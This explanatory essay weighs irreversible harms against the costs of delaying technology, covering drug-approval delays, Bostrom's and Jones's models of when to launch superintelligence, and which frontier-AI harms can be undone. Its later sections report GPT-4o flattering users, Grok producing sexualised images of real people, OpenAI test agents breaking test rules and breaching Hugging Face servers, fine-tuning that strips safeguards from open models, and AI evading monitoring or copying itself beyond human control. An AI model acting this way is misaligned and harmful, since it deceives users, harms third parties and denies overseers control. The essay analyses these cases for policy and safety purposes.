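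Tabarrok's argument also assumes that every black ball has an antidote. He thinks this is almost certain, partly because he believes there is at most about one black ball for every 500 million white ones. But he also says that no statistical analysis can settle whether the urn contains a black ball until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. So his estimate seems too precise to rely on heavily.

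The rest of Tabarrok's reply is more convincing. He points out that governments have caused most of the events that came closest to Bostrom's definition of devastation. The Khmer Rouge, for example, executed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government with total surveillance could do the same on a larger scale and would have strong reasons to crush dissent, so it might add more existential risk than it removed. Tabarrok also argues that regulation can slow the wrong people. If the United States or the UN banned a cheaper way to enrich uranium, power companies would probably obey, but a government that wanted a bomb might not.

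People can take precautions against catastrophe without mass surveillance. Governments already restrict uranium, and funders can refuse to pay for work on mirror bacteria. Such measures won't stop every determined person, but they may be enough for technologies that need a large team, rare materials or a lot of money.

### Contain first, then learn

Morone and Woodhouse propose a middle way between free experiment and prohibition. Like Goodin, they think trial and error works only when people can bear the mistakes and will notice them fairly quickly. When a technology doesn't meet these conditions, they would try to create them. They want regulators to first set cautious protections against the worst outcomes, then reduce the uncertainty through tests and close monitoring, starting with the most important risks. Regulators would then relax the precautions if the danger proves smaller than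 they feared, or tighten them if it proves greater.

If feedback will come too late, people can try several approaches at once, as the Manhattan Project did with methods for enriching uranium. If a crisis would leave no time to learn, they can practise in simulations, as pilots do.

A supporter of permissionless innovation could accept much of this, because it lets experiments continue and gives regulators a reason to withdraw rules they no longer need. Thierer complains that regulators rarely revise old rules, and Morone and Woodhouse would have them do so whenever the evidence changed.

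Their approach depends on being able to contain a technology and test it. Recombinant DNA came closest to the full system, but they admit that it was also the easiest of their five cases. Designers of early nuclear reactors relied on buildings strong enough to contain the worst credible accident. As reactors grew, nobody could guarantee that the buildings would hold, so operators had to concentrate on preventing accidents. Engineers could have melted down a real reactor as a test, but one meltdown would have revealed little about the many other ways an accident could unfold. Nobody can run a realistic test on the ozone layer. With toxic chemicals, there were too many to test. Scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of more than 60,000 chemicals for their potential to cause cancer.

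Regulators also have to decide how cautious to be, and they can keep adding safeguards until they have effectively banned the technology. American law allows no trace of any food additive that causes cancer in animals. Morone and Woodhouse consider this too strict, because chemists had become so good at detecting traces that virtually every food would fail. They also studied only unintended harm from civilian technology, and barriers that contain a careless laboratory worker's mistakes may not stop someone who wants to cause a disaster.

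### Thierer on AI

Thierer thinks the vast majority of AI falls outside his exception. In *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, he says that "killer robots", or autonomous military technology, qualify for it, and that some police profiling software may too. He expects most failures to be mundane and hard to foresee, so developers will discover them only through use. He would deal with them through lawsuits, recalls and consumer protection law.

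*Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (Thierer, 2023) gives a fuller answer to calls to control much more capable AI. Thierer wrote the study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He still wants permissionless innovation to be the default, and again treats killer robots as an exception, calling them "tangible, irreversible and catastrophic". This description omits two criteria, "immediate" and "highly probable". An AI system that escaped human control and killed large numbers of people would seem to meet the other three.

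Thierer argues mainly that global limits on such systems wouldn't work. Governments won't stop developing AI while their rivals continue, and some may cheat on any agreement. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly built them on a massive scale. Uranium is rare and hard to handle, but computing power and data are easy to get, and some AI research needs only home computers. Like Tabarrok, he thinks worldwide surveillance would itself be a disaster. He would rely on constant communication between governments and developers, informal international norms, and the United States keeping up with its adversaries.

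The warning about cheating is well founded, but the comparison with uranium is now less convincing for the most capable models. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), which Thierer wrote with Nicholas Thielman, cites a projection that companies will spend $10.3 trillion on AI infrastructure between 2025 and 2032. A government could monitor a few enormous data centres much more easily than millions of home computers. Thierer's doubts about control also make later correction look harder. Rival governments that won't agree to limits in advance may also refuse to switch off a dangerous system afterwards, and code that is hard to restrict before release is at least as hard to recall.

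The R Street Institute published the essay in September 2026 to oppose a bill in Congress that would ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Thierer and Thielman warn that the bill would damage economic growth, national security and free speech, and would give the government unprecedented power over technology. These are serious concerns, and the cost-benefit analysis that Thierer asks for should include them. It should also include the chance that superintelligence does irreversible and catastrophic harm, even if that harm is neither immediate nor highly probable.

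## Is delaying a useful technology also an irreversible harm?

A fair analysis of a ban also has to include what people lose while it lasts. If a new drug would save 10,000 lives a year, keeping it off the market for a year causes as many deaths as selling a drug that kills 10,000 people, and the deaths are irreversible in both cases. This argument began with medicines, and the investor Marc Andreessen applies it to slowing AI.

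Deaths from delaying a drug are harder to notice than deaths caused by a drug. When a drug poisons someone, a doctor may report it and a lawyer may sue, but when someone dies of a heart attack a year before a better drug arrives, nobody can tell that the drug would have saved them. *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (Gieringer, 1985) reports critics' view that this makes the FDA too cautious, because the press covers drug accidents while the victims of delay are "largely anonymous". Correcting the harm from delay therefore tends to fail at the first step, which is noticing it.

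To count these deaths, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without the delay, and how much of the delay the rules caused.

### Slow drug approval

After thalidomide, Congress passed a law in 1962 that made companies prove a new drug was effective as well as safe. It also ended a rule that let them sell a drug if the FDA did not object within 60 days. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman compared the benefit of keeping useless drugs off the market with the loss of useful ones. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he found that the law had halved the number of new drugs without reducing the share that didn't work. He put the net cost at $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death.

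Peltzman used data from before 1962 to forecast how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and blamed the law for the whole shortfall. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas object in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that other things changed too. Researchers may already have made the easy discoveries, thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug companies, and better science had made testing more expensive.

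Grabowski and colleagues used Britain, which had looser rules until 1971, as a comparison. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They concluded that regulation had roughly doubled the average cost of a new American drug, which explained more than a third of the total rise. Their estimate was deliberately low because they assumed that regulation caused none of the British decline. Their method separates regulation from other causes much better than Peltzman's, but it measures costs rather than deaths.

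Gieringer tried to count the deaths caused by delays in drug approval. He used mortality statistics and conversations with medical experts to estimate how far new drugs had cut American death rates between 1950 and 1977. He then assumed that approving every drug a year later would have postponed all those gains by a year, resulting in 32,000 to 76,000 more deaths a decade. Reported review times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months, so he estimated that delay caused 21,000 to 120,000 deaths a decade.

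He called these estimates rough. Much of the gain came from drugs for high blood pressure, which patients underused for years after approval, so approving them sooner might have saved fewer people than estimated. The calculation also treats the whole review as avoidable, although reviewers need some time to find dangerous drugs.

One of his examples is timolol, a heart drug. In November 1981 the FDA approved it for preventing second heart attacks, seven months after a study showed that it could save an estimated 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. He calculates that 4,000 to 5,800 people died because of the delay. But doctors could legally have prescribed a similar drug, already on sale, for the same purpose. They chose to wait for official approval, so regulation was only part of the cause of these deaths.

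Critics of the 1962 law also doubt that it would have stopped thalidomide. Two drug researchers quoted in Regulation magazine (Cato Institute, 2024) think the drug would still have reached the American market. Gieringer points out that 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to reveal the birth defects. The United States escaped largely because it was still reviewing the drug when the harm appeared in Europe. He argues that if every country had been equally cautious, the disaster might have happened in America. The delay had option value for Americans because they could learn from countries that had not waited.

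A 1992 law provides better evidence. It let the FDA charge drug companies fees and hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that earlier access to drugs had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had caused the loss of at most 56,000. *Peltzman Revisited* similarly finds very large net benefits from the accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In both cases companies still had to test their products on people, so the results support faster reviews much more than they support abandoning tests.

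### Golden rice and nuclear power

Golden rice is genetically modified to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds and kills children in poor countries. In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million years of life over the previous decade because of the delay in introducing the rice. Using an option-value model, they calculated that waiting made sense only if the government saw approval as costing at least $199 million a year, and they took this as a sign of the opposition's power.

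This method assumes that the government's caution explains the delay. But the first version of the rice, announced in 2000, contained little beta-carotene. A much richer version followed in 2005, and breeders later set aside their leading line because it yielded too little. Strict rules and opposition to genetically modified crops probably slowed this work, but the study doesn't separate their effect from that of the technical problems. Its estimate is therefore better evidence of what a finished, widely eaten rice could have achieved than of how many deaths regulation caused.

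The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009. They calculated how many people would have died if fossil fuels, mostly coal, had produced the electricity that came from reactors. They also estimated that nuclear power caused about 4,900 deaths over the same period.

Their study measures the benefit of reactors that were built and does not count deaths from regulation. Counting those deaths would require estimating how many more reactors would have been built under lighter rules, and what those reactors would have replaced. High costs and slower growth in electricity demand also stopped many projects.

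Closing a working reactor gives clearer evidence, because the plant already exists. In a 2019 working paper, Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used a model of the German electricity market to compare the country's nuclear phase-out with keeping the plants open. They estimated that the phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mostly because of pollution from the fossil fuels that replaced nuclear power.

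### Astronomical waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) considers a much larger loss from delay. Suppose people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, with ten billion people living around each of its ten trillion or so stars. Every second of delay would then lose the chance for more than ten trillion people to live.

Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed, even though the loss of future lives through delay seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Extinction would lose all of those lives, while a delay would lose only a tiny share. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the settled future lasted a billion years and each year were equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of the total, while a one-percentage-point risk of extinction would lose a hundredth in expectation. Removing that risk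 would therefore justify a delay of up to ten million years.

The conclusion depends on counting people who may never exist. On a person-affecting view, the people who matter are mainly those who are alive now or will be born anyway. If humanity had gone extinct in 2003, some six billion people would have lost about 40 years of life each, which is terrible but comparable with the harm from poverty and disease. If advanced technology could stop ageing, living people would have a strong reason to want it before they died. Bostrom said that someone with this view must balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

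### When to launch superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to weigh the harm of delay against the risk of catastrophe. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, because about 170,000 people already die every day.

His simplest model assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and raise this to 1,400 years. If x is the probability that launching it kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, this limit falls to 33 per cent.

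These limits apply when the only options are to launch now or never. Bostrom then adds the option of waiting while researchers make the system safer. The table shows the best delay in some of his cases. In two columns, he values each year of life 3 per cent less than the year before.

| Risk if launched now | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 10% a year, future discounted | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 1% a year, future discounted |
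|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | No delay | No delay |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | No delay | 29.1 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 14.3 years | 75.8 years |

Without discounting, people should wait until another year of safety work would save fewer lives than the delay would lose. If the risk from launching falls by a tenth each year, that point comes when the risk is about 19 per cent. Another year would then cut the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But in this model 2.5 per cent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them, or 2 per cent of everyone, would have survived a launch.

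The 2.5 per cent annual death rate is too high for short delays. In the model, everyone has the same chance of dying each year, but most people are fairly young and unlikely to die soon. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 0.76 per cent of the world's population dies each year. With that death rate, the formula gives a delay of about 11 years instead of eight months in the 20 per cent case, and a risk at launch of about 6 per cent. The best delay would be somewhat shorter than 11 years, because today's population would grow older during the delay.

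The model also assumes that people need superintelligence to cure ageing. Bostrom accepts that if other research greatly reduced deaths from ageing, it might make sense to wait decades longer.

In a more detailed version of the analysis, safety research speeds up once developers have a system they can study. He therefore favours moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He stresses that the analysis leaves out future generations and does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full Speed Ahead*, Haggstrom still reads the paper as mostly an argument for rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

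### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth. In his first model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent risk of killing everyone. Because the growth rate is ten times the risk, the model implies that people should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption, so they should keep using it until that ratio reaches ten.

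How long that takes depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to people's well-being, they should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer and run a 33 per cent risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, as many economists assume, the value of life reaches the limit after only 4.5 years. People would then be 57 per cent richer, having run a 4 per cent risk. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent instead of 1, they should not use the AI at all in either case.

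People accept far more risk for longer lives than for greater wealth. In a second model, where the risk comes all at once, people whose value of extra consumption falls faster accept at most a 4.9 per cent risk of extinction in return for 10 per cent annual growth. If the AI also halves the death rate, they accept up to 29 per cent. Extra consumption is worth less to people who already have a lot, but extra years of life are directly comparable with the years that extinction would take away.

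Counting future people does not always justify more caution in Jones's analysis. If the same number of people are born every year and AI would double everyone's lifespan, he finds that someone who gives all generations equal weight would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction, because every later generation would benefit. But this compares using AI now with never using it. If people could get the same longer lives a century later at a much lower risk, they would lose only a century of those benefits by waiting. Jones acknowledges that delay may be better while the risk can still be reduced.

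He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Those people should accept less risk than his models imply.

Societies can also spend money on reducing the risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on this is justified in most of the cases he considers, even when he gives no weight to the welfare of future generations.

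### Comparing delay with disaster

A person who dies because a cure was delayed is harmed as irreversibly as one killed by a dangerous product. A society's losses from delay usually grow each year until it lifts the restriction, whereas extinction would eliminate all later gains at once.

Dividing the expected loss that a delay prevents by the loss from each year of waiting gives a rough limit on how long to wait. Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year but has a 5 per cent chance of killing 500,000 people before anyone could withdraw it. The expected toll is 25,000 deaths, so if research could settle whether the drug is that dangerous, a delay of up to about two and a half years would be worthwhile.

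The longest delay that can be justified to reduce extinction risk depends heavily on whose lives count. If only people alive today count, removing one percentage point of risk saves an expected 82 million lives or so. About 62 million people die each year, so this would justify a delay of up to about 16 months for a technology that would prevent every death, or about 13 years for one that would prevent only a tenth of deaths. If all possible future people count, *Astronomical Waste* puts the limit at ten million years.

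But delay can prolong other dangers, so even someone who gives weight to future people may not want to wait very long. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the risks of waiting against the one-off risk of launching a superintelligent system. It concludes that a launch risk of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Suppose nuclear war, engineered diseases and other dangers together have a 0.1 per cent chance of causing extinction each year, and a successful superintelligence would remove them. If the risk that superintelligence itself causes extinction starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, humanity has the best chance of long-term survival if it waits about 29 years to launch, when that risk is just under 1 per cent. At current death rates, more than a fifth of the people alive today would die during that wait. If the other dangers carried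 a 1 per cent risk each year, the best wait would be about eight years, and the risk at launch would be about 9 per cent.

All these calculations assume that people will end the delay when it stops being worthwhile, but they may not. The Philippines approved golden rice for commercial growing in 2021, and an appeals court halted it in 2024. An industry can also lose the ability to build what it once built. American companies started building almost no reactors for three decades. The next two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate, partly because builders and suppliers had lost experience.

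Bostrom describes how a pause on AI could become permanent without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they may keep preferring to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, unless one country or international body controlled the technology. A pause could also push research into secret or military projects. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI might advance more suddenly once the pause ended.

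But people sometimes correct harmful delays. In October 1988 more than a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters, which made the victims of delay much more visible. Over the next few years the agency created faster routes for drugs against deadly diseases. American biologists also regained permission for experiments with recombinant DNA within a few years.

A ban that lasted forever could be as bad as extinction by the standard of *Astronomical Waste*. But unlike extinction, a ban lasts only if governments keep enforcing it, and each new generation can repeal it.

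## Which harms from frontier AI can be undone?

Every day of a pause on frontier AI has a downside, so it matters which harms people could correct later instead. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's. Governments may entrench ineffective rules by acting too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm by waiting for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is much milder for harms that people can correct.

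To judge whether harms can be corrected, it makes more sense to group them by what somebody would have to put right than by cause. The International AI Safety Report groups risks by cause, into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. A criminal might misuse a chatbot or a stolen copy of the model behind it, and both count as malicious use. But the developer can change the chatbot in a day and may never recover the stolen copy.

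### How a hosted model behaves

A hosted model runs on computers that its developer or another provider controls, so the provider can change it for every user at once. OpenAI did this in April 2025, after an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, caused it to flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

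OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, partly from users' feedback. Late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was complete about five days after the release began, whereas carmakers have been trying to reach the last of Takata's airbags for more than a decade.

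OpenAI could have noticed the fault before the release. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement. It had also tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Releasing software in stages works poorly when early users like the fault. One likely cause of the sycophancy was that OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes reward a chatbot for agreeing with them.

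Bringing back the old version did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice, for instance by quitting a job. The five-day correction also fixed only the sudden change and left a slower problem, users' emotional reliance on the model, in place. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI later listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among the improvements of GPT-5, its next main model, over GPT-4o. By the time OpenAI tried to replace GPT-4o, many people had grown attached to it.

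### Dependence on a model

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, and enough users objected that OpenAI restored it for paying customers. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. One reason OpenAI (2026) gave was that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day. In a service with 100 million daily users, that would be 100,000 people.

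*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analyses 1,482 posts from the protest and finds signs of emotional attachment, such as treating GPT-4o as a companion, in 27 per cent of them. Other protesters complained that they had lost the model without warning after spending months adapting their work to it. Wu, who collected 61,846 posts, also finds objections to how OpenAI made the decision and doubts about whether the newer models were adequate replacements. These findings don't measure how common dependence is among ordinary users, because people who post in a protest are not typical.

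*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional warmth can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal, which makes their attachment a safety concern. OpenAI could have switched GPT-4o off at any time, but doing so would have hurt customers it wanted to keep. Their resistance delayed the retirement by about six months. Within fifteen months, some users had come to depend on GPT-4o so much that it was hard to withdraw, which is the late stage of Collingridge's dilemma.

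Dependence on a chatbot is still fairly easy to undo, since its users can learn to work with another one. A hospital that had handed its scheduling to an AI system and let go the staff who used to do it would find its dependence much harder to undo. It could hire and train new people, but patients would need care in the meantime. In Verbruggen's terms, the arrangement becomes more rigid as the cost of reversing it rises, even if nobody decides to make it permanent.

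Withdrawing a hosted model can also cause a loss that its users can't undo. Wu notes that the last fixed version of GPT-4o still available to software developers dated from November 2024, so people who preferred the later version couldn't return to it. They could have kept that version if they had been able to download it.

### Content that has already spread

A provider can change a hosted model quickly, but it can't take back what the model has already produced. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed. Grok posted the results publicly, including images of children.

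Because the images were public, people noticed at once. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported on 3 January that a post from Grok's account had admitted "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes. Two days later, AI Forensics published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), an analysis of more than 20,000 of the chatbot's images. But xAI did not restrict the feature until 9 January, and then it only limited the editing of existing images to paying users, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. X restricted the undressing of real people in images on 14 January.

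The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. A more conservative count by The New York Times (2026) found at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The Center based its estimate on a sample it sorted with an AI tool, and Engadget points out that the estimate doesn't separate altered photographs of real people from images generated from text alone. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes all three million as non-consensual, which the estimate can't support.

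Even with these doubts, hesitating clearly allowed more harm. Grok produced an average of about 270,000 sexualised images a day by the higher estimate, and xAI let six days pass between promising urgent fixes and imposing its first restriction. The company did not have to search for the cause and could have switched the feature off for everyone within hours, so nearly all the delay was time spent deciding.

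Once the images had spread, nobody could delete every copy. Platforms can block a known image by matching its digital fingerprint, but this doesn't remove it from private devices or websites that refuse to take part. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that an investigation had found explicit images still on the Grok platform.

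Regulators moved even more slowly. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, was still publishing updates on its Grok investigation in October. An EU ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December, eleven months after the flood of images. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needed another rule or only had to enforce existing law. Either approach could prevent new images but would not restore the victims' privacy.

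### What AI agents do in other people's systems

The nonprofits' lawsuit cites a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by models that OpenAI was testing. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) dates the first signs to late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents breaking the rules of their tests. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but staff decided that the test could continue, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The attack came on 11 July, and OpenAI took about another week to understand what was happening. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible on 21 July.

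Sabin reports that the agents reached 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that they accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but says the company found no tampering with the public models and data on its site. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI shut down the unreleased model that had been running 95 per cent of the agents.

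Most of this damage was repairable. Hugging Face could replace what the agents had compromised, and OpenAI could still switch the agents off. Booth judges that the immediate consequences were limited, but that similar behaviour in a hospital or a power grid could have done much more harm. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup, and a bank can sometimes reverse a payment, but if an agent cuts the power to a ventilator and the patient dies, the harm is permanent.

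Noticing the problem was the weakest step. More than six weeks passed between the first signs and the attack, far longer than OpenAI needed to withdraw the flattering version of GPT-4o. Tracing the cause was also difficult. OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, but they had six days to study more than a thousand transcripts and relied on one of the company's models to read many of them. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they had little chance to learn how the trouble began.

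Developers can make such harms easier to correct by preparing for them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of research priorities from more than 100 contributors, advises that agents should have no more access than they need, carry an identity that others can trace, leave records that others can check, and stay easy to interrupt. Restricting access limits how much there is to repair. The other measures help people find out which agent did something and stop it, but only if somebody is monitoring the agent.

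### Dangerous knowledge

If a chatbot explains to someone how to make a weapon, its developer can close the account and improve the safeguards, but it can't remove what that person has learned. The Singapore Consensus finds that AI models now outperform experts with doctorates on some tests of biological and chemical skills that could help cause harm, and that people can consistently bypass the models' safeguards. The provider of a hosted model may at least have a record of the conversation, so it has some chance of noticing and warning the police.

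Dangerous knowledge can't be taken back once it spreads, but an attack that uses it may still be prevented. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and time, and other people can intervene at each of these points. For example, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues recommend screening orders for synthetic DNA worldwide, so that a supplier can refuse a dangerous request wherever the customer got the idea.

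Some knowledge also loses its value. If an AI model reveals a flaw in a piece of software, engineers can write a patch, and attackers can no longer use the flaw against computers that have installed it. Owners may be slow to install the patch, as they were with the Code Red worm. But there is no equally quick fix for people vulnerable to a new disease, because a vaccine takes longer to develop and distribute.

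### Released or stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update with its release of an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month from Hugging Face alone. OpenAI could stop offering it and Hugging Face could delete its copy, but neither company could stop people from running or sharing the copies they already had. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models as coming with "no undo button".

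The usual ways of correcting a hosted model depend on control that a developer gives up when it lets users download the model. The developer can't see who is using the downloaded copies or what for, so it may never notice a harm or be able to trace it. It can publish a safer version, but only users who want that version will install it. It can also supply filters that block dangerous requests, but users can leave them out.

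Users can also fine-tune the model, training it further on new examples so that it stops refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that people have done this to thousands of text models, and that altered open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Anyone who alters a model can share the copy, so others don't need to fine-tune it themselves. Fine-tuning for an innocent purpose can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

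Licences don't restore control either. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta's open-weight models, which Chinese developers allegedly used for military purposes even though the licence prohibited it.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can open a closed model later but can't close an open one. Keeping the weights private therefore has option value. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous abilities for open releases than for hosted models. Their conclusion is somewhat more credible because three of the framework's contributors work for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models itself.

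Developers can do some of the correcting in advance by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that there is less for a user to bring back. Casper and colleagues report that this has greatly reduced some models' knowledge of biological dangers, although one attempt on gpt-oss failed. They also suggest offering a model through a hosted service first, to look for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. This resembles the small trial in the worked example, but customers of a hosted service can't alter the model freely, so the developer would also have to test what people could do with it after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues accept that someone with enough data can undo any safeguard, so developers can at best make doing so expensive.

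Stolen weights are just as hard to recall. The developer may not know about the theft, and may have relied on filters that the thief doesn't have to use. A thief who keeps the model secret limits how many people can misuse it, but makes misuse harder to notice.

Not every harm from an irreversible model release is permanent. A downloaded model stays the same unless somebody improves it, while defences against it can keep improving. If engineers fix the software flaws a model can find, existing copies become less dangerous. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues therefore want more research into how societies can withstand misuse, since nobody can rely on preventing it once the weights are public.

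### Is it still right to release them?

Supporters of open weights answer that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to existing dangers. If a criminal could get the same help from a textbook or an older model, one more model changes little. OpenAI made this comparison before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, but that other open-weight models did about as well. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release might still add some new ability, and OpenAI went ahead.

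Marginal risk is the right thing to measure, but Zhang warns that developers often struggle to agree on a baseline. Small additions can also build up. Suppose each new open-weight model raises the chance that a certain kind of attack succeeds by one percentage point over the best model already available. Every developer can truthfully say its own release adds very little, but after 20 releases the chance of success has risen by 20 points, and nobody can take any of the models back.

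Open weights can also help defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading hosted models, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI that they could run on their own computers. It helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The attackers were closed models, so keeping their weights private had not protected Hugging Face.

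This is good evidence that defenders need capable models they can rely on in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of every model, because providers could instead give known defenders a version with fewer restrictions. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models. Zhang doubts that openness favours defenders overall, because a defender has to guard every way in and an attacker needs only one. Early surveys of experts suggest that attackers may have the advantage, at least in the short term. But open weights allow independent research and let people adapt models to languages that large companies neglect. Tse and colleagues cite the International AI Safety Report's view that such benefits may outweigh the added risk.

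A third defence of open release is that rivals will soon publish something just as capable. The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones has narrowed. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind, depending on the task. In July 2026 the Singapore Consensus put the gap at 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability.

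If a rival will publish an equally capable model in three months, a developer that keeps its weights private prevents at most three months of misuse. That could be enough time to fix many software flaws, but not to prepare for a new disease. The argument for publishing because a rival soon will is also partly circular. Rivals' models become public because developers keep publishing them, and if each developer publishes because the others will, none of them has shown that publication is safe.

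A short gap also means that warnings about closed models soon apply to open ones. Zhang reports that, in February 2026, Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction. This did not show that the model could give such help. But if the Singapore Consensus is right about the gap, open-weight models will reach the same level between May 2026 and February 2027, and their developers will be unable to withdraw them if models at that level turn out to be capable of giving such help.

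### Lasting loss of human control

People would permanently lose control of AI if AI systems acted against their wishes and nobody could ever stop them. Every step of correction might fail. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer might not notice the danger beforehand. Developers also increasingly use AI systems to supervise other AI systems, according to the Singapore Consensus, which makes it harder for people to check what the systems are doing. If the systems had copied themselves to computers in many countries, nobody could be sure of reaching every copy. Repairing the harm would mean taking power back from the systems.

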